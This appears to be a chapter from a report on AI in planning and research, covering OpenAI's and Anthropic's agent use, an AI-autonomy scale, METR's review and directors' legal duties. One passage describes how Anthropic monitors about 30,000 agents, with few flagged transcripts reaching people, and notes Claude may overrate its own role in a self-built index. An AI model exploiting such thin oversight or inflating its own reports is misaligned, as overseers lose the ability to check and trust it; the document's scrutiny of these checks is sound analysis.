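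The AI-supported workshops were associated with a bigger improvement in self-rated decision quality where managers thought their company was good at running its present business while exploring new ones. A similar test of whether being good at bringing new ideas to market made a difference was not significant. But the two estimated effects, 0.29 and 0.18, are close given their uncertainty, so the study does not show that one ability matters more than the other.

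The KPMG consultants found scenario creation one of the hardest activities to support with AI, but the Taiwanese managers were pleased with a tool that wrote scenarios for them. Both reactions make sense if it is easy for a model to write a readable scenario but hard for a model to write one that fits the company.

### Research planning at OpenAI

AI companies have published more about their own use of AI than most organisations have. Their research also involves planning under uncertainty, since they have to choose which ideas to pursue with limited staff and computing power. They are unusual because they sell the tools and their staff know them well.

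OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The work mostly uses coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs over many steps. By mid-August 2026, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of work by staff in OpenAI's research organisation.

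A researcher typically gives the agent a task, and the agent writes code, runs experiments or looks for faults. According to OpenAI, "people still set our research priorities". Its staff also shortlist findings and proposals to follow up, and make the final decision on whether to expand, pause or release a system.

OpenAI supports this with a breakdown of its agents' output into six kinds of work. One of these, high-level planning, covers deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. It made up a minimal fraction of the output, but OpenAI measured output in tokens, and plans are short. An agent might write 500,000 tokens of code in a day, while a list of five possible research directions takes about 1,000. If a researcher asked for such a list every morning, planning's share would rise to only 0.2 per cent, yet the list could influence everything the team did next.

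For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. The figure doesn't distinguish changes of direction from minor corrections, and it relies on classifications made by an AI system.

According to OpenAI's account of its summer, the company restricted where its researchers could run a new model called Astra on 7 August, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the work OpenAI analysed. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. OpenAI does not report who drew up the alternatives for the restriction or the reallocation, or whether agents suggested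 any of them. Its statement that people decide could be accurate and still leave open how much AI influenced the options.

### What it means that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the figure was below 1 per cent in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* gives 1 per cent in March. Claude's involvement was at the level of "collaborates" or above in more than 90 per cent of the work, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

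These words come from a scale in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. The paper divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI had automated each one.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Not used | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1. Marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, ideas or polishing | The work, much as before |
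| 2. Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Directs most of it and reviews everything |
| 3. Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Makes the decisions and fits the parts together |
| 4. Leads | Does most of the task from a general request | Supervises, corrects and approves the result |
| 5. Autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

If the ferry company's planning officer worked with a model at level 3, he might ask for ideas, pick four, tell the model which to develop and assemble the final list himself. At level 4, he would ask for a fleet plan and get a finished one. He would still set the task and could approve the plan or send it back, but the model would make most of the choices in between, including which other plans to consider and drop.

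Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, explains that people supply the goal in engineering work but no longer have to supply the method. OpenAI describes the same division. Anthropic also reports large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals, so the 26 per cent does not mean that Claude decides a quarter of what Anthropic researches. The shift to level 4 matters because someone who approves one finished result may know less about the rejected alternatives than someone who picked from a list.

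IT之家's *Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic made its index. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. If Claude tends to overestimate its own contribution, the index will be too high. A high figure could also help Anthropic sell Claude.

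The rise from 1 to 26 per cent may also exaggerate how much the work changed. If 100 tasks were rated on a continuous scale and those above 3.5 counted as "leads", moving 25 tasks from 3.4 to 3.6 would raise the index by 25 points, although each task had changed only slightly. A much larger improvement, from 2.6 to 3.4, would not raise the index.

Approving results becomes difficult with so many agents. About 30,000 were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software checked each action before an agent could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. A second system reviewed completed work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person, according to Mint. These figures show that people can read very little of the process that leads to each result. They don't show how carefully staff reviewed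 the results themselves, because the checks were for dangerous behaviour, not poor research.

### An outside review of Anthropic

Self-reported figures like these are easier to trust if someone independent can check them. Anthropic had earlier used a survey of its staff's use of AI to support a conclusion about risk, but METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the survey provided little evidence for it. The problems included the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty people have in estimating how much AI helps them.

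METR had much more access for its second review, published in November 2026. It analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

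The company told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, not from AI working alone, but METR noted signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who cited METR's conclusion that AI alone cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

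Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR considered most informative. McCandlish argued that publishing the details would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster. The review is still stronger evidence than the company's own index, since METR saw the data and drew its own conclusions. But faster improvement does not show that the company chose its research projects well, or that people chose them without relying on AI's suggestions.

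### Who is responsible for the choice

If a board picks an AI-drafted plan and it goes badly, the directors remain responsible for the decision. Company law has rules about relying on other people's work, though legislators wrote them with human advisers in mind.

Section 173 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement. They can take advice as long as the final judgement is their own, so reading four fleet plans drafted by an AI model and choosing one would not by itself breach the duty. A resolution always to adopt the plan the software ranked highest would be much harder to defend, because the directors would have given up their judgement before seeing the plans. The Act makes exceptions for certain agreements the company has entered into and for conduct its constitution authorises, but buying a planning tool would not obviously qualify as either.

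Section 174 adds a duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence. English courts have long allowed directors to delegate work, but expect them to keep supervising the people who do it. The High Court applied this rule after a trader's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995. A court could apply the same reasoning to software, and the ferry directors would then have to understand at least what the system did and where it was likely to fail.

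Section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers good-faith reliance on reports from any other person, if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company selected the person with reasonable care.

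A language model is not obviously a "person" in this sense. If the planning officer uses a model to draft a report, checks it and presents it under his own name, the directors can argue that they relied on an employee. A director who privately asks a chatbot which ship to buy has a much weaker argument, because no officer, employee or outside expert has presented anything to the company.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting. They had relied largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had seen no valuation study. The court held that the law protects directors who rely on a senior officer's report in good faith, but not those who rely on it blindly. A board could make the same mistake with a neat set of AI-drafted plans, particularly if nobody asks where the cost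 figures came from.

No court or regulator appears to have decided how either the British duty or the Delaware protection applies to advice from a language model. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal dealt with a simpler question, after Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. That case concerned a company's duty to a customer, so it does not settle what directors owe their company.

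Until a court rules on the point, directors can best protect themselves by recording their reasoning. The ferry board could keep the request, all the drafts, the surveyor's report and a note of why it preferred the two small ships. If the minutes state only that the system ranked the large ship first, the directors would struggle to show that they had used their own judgement.
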